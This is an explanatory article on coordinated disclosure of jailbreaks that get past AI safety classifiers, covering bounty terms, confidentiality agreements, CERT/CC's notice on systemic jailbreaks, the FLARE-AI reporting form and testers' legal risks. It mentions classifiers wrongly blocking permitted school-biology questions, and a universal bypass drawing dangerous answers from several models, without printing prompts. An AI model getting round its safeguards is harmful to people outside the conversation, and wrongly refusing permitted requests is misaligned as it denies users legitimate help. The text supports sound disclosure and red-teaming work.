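Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure, which means first telling whoever can fix the flaw and publishing later on agreed terms. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has managed such disclosures since 1988. It passes each report to the affected companies and publishes an advisory once they have fixed the flaw.

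### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets forbidden help past a classifier in 4 of 40 attempts. Coordinated disclosure would then go as follows:

1. The tester records the exact prompt and answers, the number of attempts, the date, the model version, the platform and the type of account.
2. The tester checks the finding by repeating the prompt in fresh sessions and confirming that the written policy forbids the answer. They then stop, because Anthropic and other companies ask researchers not to exploit a flaw further than they need to in order to prove it exists.
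3. The tester privately notifies the developer, along with any other developer whose model has the same weakness.
4. The tester and the developer agree on a publication date. Traditionally, the researcher keeps quiet for a few months while the developer works on a repair.
5. After the repair, the tester sends the prompt again. They also send harmless questions on the same subject, to see whether the classifier now blocks more of them.
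6. The tester publishes the finding and says how long the repair took, but leaves out the prompt if it could still help attackers.

This works less well for classifiers than for ordinary software. A software company can often stop an attack by correcting a few lines of code. The developer of a classifier usually has to retrain it, which makes the bypass succeed less often but may not stop it. Retraining can also make the classifier block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's June repair did. The tester and the developer therefore have to agree on what counts as fixed.

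The same prompt may also work on one attempt and fail on the next. If the attempts are independent, a developer who tries a prompt with a 10% success rate five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The developer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The tester needs as many attempts to check the repair, and 29 failures would show only that the success rate is probably below 10%.

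False positives hardly fit the process. The tester has no reason to delay publishing them, and developers tend to treat a wrongful block as a customer complaint, so the tester gets no deadline for a reply and no credit for the finding. Anthropic pays outsiders for reporting flaws through its bug bounty and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But the bounty excludes problems with the model's "content and responses", which seems to include wrongful refusals.

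### What companies' policies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched for policies on company websites and bug bounty platforms. They also used archived copies to trace changes back to 2018.

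Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public reporting channel. About 40% offered rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address. In their policies, 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Eleven policies mentioned bypasses, and three of these accepted bypass reports while eight excluded them.

The three acceptances make up 27% of the policies that mention bypasses, but only about 1% of all the companies. Neither figure describes the leading AI developers well, because many companies in the sample sell data tools or applications built on someone else's model. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't cover the programme Anthropic later set up for Fable 5.

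Eight of the companies said they excluded some kinds of AI flaws because the reports showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the problems could not be reproduced. Google said it excluded bypasses because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

The point about sessions makes sense for ordinary software, where security teams mainly protect one customer from another. It is much weaker for a safety classifier, which is supposed to protect people outside the conversation from the user. Complete prevention may well be infeasible, but Anthropic's June fix suggests a developer can block most uses of one reported technique within weeks.

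Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies' AI. Most concerned harmful or misleading content, whereas the policies more readily accepted reports of technical flaws such as unauthorised access to data. The companies have therefore built their reporting systems mainly for problems other than those that testers of safety classifiers study.

### Current programmes and their terms

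Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, reviewed the main developers' channels for AI Frontiers in August 2026. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report bypasses. This table combines their account with Anthropic's published terms:

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
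| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; publication after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology bypasses | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000; confidentiality agreement covers even repaired bypasses |
| Anthropic's general bug bounty | Software flaws; sends bypass reports to an email address | Anyone | No reward for bypasses |
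| OpenAI's biology bounty | Biology bypasses | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google's feedback forms | Individual harmful or unlawful answers | Any user | No promise of action |

Anthropic launched the Fable 5 programme with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, when it published its draft severity scale. Researchers can report the same bypass to other developers, which makes the programme much more open than the biology bounty.

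Under the biology terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the company's latest model with the current classifiers. They look for a universal bypass that gets detailed answers to those questions, and Anthropic grades the results with an internal scoring guide.

Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they took part. Without permission, they may not disclose the questions, any details of the classifiers, any bypass (even after Anthropic has repaired it), or "any other information related to the Program". A participant who measured a false negative rate would therefore need Anthropic's consent to publish it. Anthropic, however, may publish the data that participants submit.

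Keeping the questions and any working bypass secret is reasonable, but there is a much weaker case for never disclosing bypasses that have been repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these confidentiality agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public, and suggest that Anthropic opened its cyber programme under pressure from the suspension of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked them why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

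OpenAI also commissions work from a network of outside testers. It vets applicants and decides which to use, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. These testers have permission, but OpenAI decides what they examine.

Google told researchers that bypasses need long-term work across several disciplines and are better reported through its products' feedback tools than through a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A thumbs-down lets the user mark an answer as unsafe but produces no acknowledgement. On a separate form for unlawful content, Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe a method that works on many questions, so Google could remove one bad answer without learning about the bypass that produced it.

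### When a bypass affects several developers

In September 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal bypass that worked on models from several companies. He began notifying the affected developers that month and has withheld the prompt from the public.

In October he sent a report to the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI. He included screenshots of several extremely dangerous answers, with sensitive details removed, but received only an automated reply. Newer SpaceXAI models resisted the bypass much better, but the company has not confirmed that it acted on his report. Google had no suitable channel, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs would have required him to accept confidentiality terms. He and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts inside companies to get attention for such findings. Some developers have since fixed the weakness, but others have released new models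 without addressing it.

This is one researcher's account, and the companies may remember it differently. Gleave's experience suggests better connections solve only part of the problem. FAR.AI tests models for several leading developers before release, and he says the developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

Confidentiality terms make it harder to report a flaw that affects several AI services. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report such a flaw separately to each organisation, but someone who submits a bypass to Anthropic's biology bounty may not disclose it outside the programme without permission. A careful researcher would have to notify the other companies before submitting the bypass, or ask Anthropic for permission and wait.

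A coordinator can take over much of this work. CERT/CC did so in 2025 after two researchers each reported a bypass that affected most of the leading chatbots. Its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), records that it notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. CERT/CC published the notice on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

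The notice says that various companies changed their services. DeepSeek described the finding as a traditional bypass rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its safeguards. The notice records no statement from the other six companies, but CERT/CC published it anyway. Under Anthropic's general bug bounty policy, by contrast, researchers must wait for the company's written confirmation before telling anyone else, and the policy sets no time limit.

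A fixed publication date stops a company from burying a report, but it can also expose users if the company needs longer to fix the flaw. This matters more for classifiers than for most software because a fix may be only partial. Researchers could disclose on the agreed date that a bypass exists, and publish the method later or never. This would keep pressure on the company and give attackers less information.

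### FLARE-AI and a central clearinghouse

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make it easier to report a flaw to several organisations. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

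FLARE-AI is an open-source form that asks a few questions about the problem and then shows only the relevant fields. Only six fields are required. Developers told the researchers that naming only "Claude" is too vague, because they need to know the version, the mode, the person's location and how the person reached the model (for example, through the website or the API). Reports can also describe the flaw, its possible harm, the people affected and how to reproduce it.

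The person reporting can download the report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinators and public incident databases at once. The report uses a standard format that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI can pass reports into CERT/CC's process, according to AI Frontiers, but it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage with it.

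FLARE-AI defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition draws partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, which also criticised the lack of coordination between reporting systems. It arguably covers a classifier that blocks school biology when its developer's own rules allow it. If so, testers could formally report false positives as flaws, though a developer could still ignore the reports.

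Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- Confidentiality agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and let them notify governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their rules for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
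- Developers should regularly share data about bypasses and repairs with one another.

Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify all the affected developers and governments at once, and set a limited period of secrecy. It would also pay researchers from a fund the developers provide and publish how long each repair took. Those figures would supply some of the missing evidence on whether disclosure leads to repairs.

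A clearinghouse would address most of the problems in Barton-Cooper's case, since he could have reported once and left it to follow up with the companies. It would also hold a large collection of working bypasses, which attackers would want to steal. The authors propose identity checks for submitters and secure storage for shared data, but they don't explain how the organisation would protect the whole collection. If developers funded its bounties, it could also become reluctant to criticise them.

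### Legal risks for testers

Searching for a bypass usually breaks a developer's usage policy, even if the tester reports it responsibly. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Many AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. According to the Stanford brief, companies still often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

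An account ban can end a study early and leave the tester without a tool they need for other work. Bans can also affect people who weren't testing a safeguard. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a post by a user who said OpenAI had banned their account for cyber abuse after they used its coding tool, Codex, to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer replied that people should not lose their accounts simply for reverse engineering, called the restrictions largely accidental and said the company was fixing them.

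Testers in the United States also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Neither law was written with safety classifiers in mind, and how far they apply is unclear. A tester with a valid account has permission to use the model, but a company could argue that this doesn't include permission to defeat its safeguards. GitHub addresses this uncertainty in its bug bounty by declaring that research that follows its rules is authorised under both laws.

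A company's permission can't remove every risk. Longpre and colleagues describe strict-liability cases, in which a person can break the law regardless of intent. The main example is child sexual abuse material. Someone testing whether a classifier blocks it could commit an offence by keeping or sending the evidence, and only one of the 12 reporting systems included guidance on this.

The danger is much lower for a tester who sends school biology questions, because the usage policy allows those questions. Hundreds of blocks in an afternoon could still trigger an operator's monitoring. Asking the developer for permission would help, but the developer would then know which questions to expect.

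### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those that mentioned AI flaws had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. But a clause may not help someone who reports a bypass if the policy excludes bypasses.

In its general bug bounty policy, published on HackerOne on 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and report vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy's rules. Anthropic decides who has acted in good faith. Bypasses are out of scope, but the company asks people to email them. The policy doesn't make clear whether people who do so have the same legal protection.

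The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against good-faith security researchers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice has found a safety problem without breaking into a computer or stealing data, and a prosecutor might not consider that security research.

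HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January to fill this gap. Each company chooses whether to adopt it. The table compares the two:

| | Justice Department policy, 2022 | HackerOne's AI safe harbour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Federal prosecutors | Each company that adopts it |
| Research covered | Good-faith security research | Good-faith AI research, including work on safety |
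| Criminal law | No charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The company will not report the researcher |
| Lawsuits | Not covered | The company will not sue, and will support the researcher if others do |
| Terms of service | Not covered | Limited exemption |

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* limits these promises to research on systems that the company owns or controls, and to findings that researchers report while its programme is active. A bank that adopts the safe harbour for a customer service chatbot running on Claude can permit tests of its own software, but not attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. Someone studying a bypass that affects five developers would need a similar promise from each of them.

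HackerOne's launch announcement names no company that had adopted the AI safe harbour. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May bug bounty policy doesn't show the AI safe harbour as in force. Anthropic's previous disclosure programme, now closed, included HackerOne's older safe harbour for software research. The bug bounty that replaced it uses Anthropic's own wording.

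Adopting the commitments would be a small burden for a developer that already wants these reports. But they are voluntary, and a company could withdraw later. They also don't make a company fix the problems researchers find.

### Why developers limit probing

Developers have good reason not to give everyone permission to test their safeguards. Honest testing can look just like an attack, so if the terms allowed anyone to search for bypasses for research, attackers who were caught could claim to be researchers.

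Anthropic's biology bounty offers a practical way around this problem. Participants test a separate copy of the model, so Anthropic knows which requests come from authorised researchers and can treat similar requests on its public service as suspicious. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier programme that let outsiders test classifiers before public deployment, so that weaknesses could be fixed before they endangered anyone.

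Both arrangements let the developer control who takes part, and people who depend on an invitation may hesitate to publish criticism. A separate copy may also behave differently from the public service, especially if account trust signals affect the classifier's decisions. Researchers who want to know what ordinary customers experience still need to test through ordinary accounts.

Fear of lawsuits may also make companies reluctant to accept reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this warning and suggest that the concern may explain some companies' silence, but they have no direct evidence. A company that refuses reports would still face the risk itself and would know less about it.

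Few of these reasons justify restricting tests that use plainly harmless questions. A developer could publicly permit anyone to send a few hundred textbook questions and publish the block rates, without a confidentiality agreement. Contrast pairs are harder, because they can show where the decision boundary lies even when every question is harmless. A developer could reasonably ask to see the design of such a test first and to agree with the tester on how much detail to publish.
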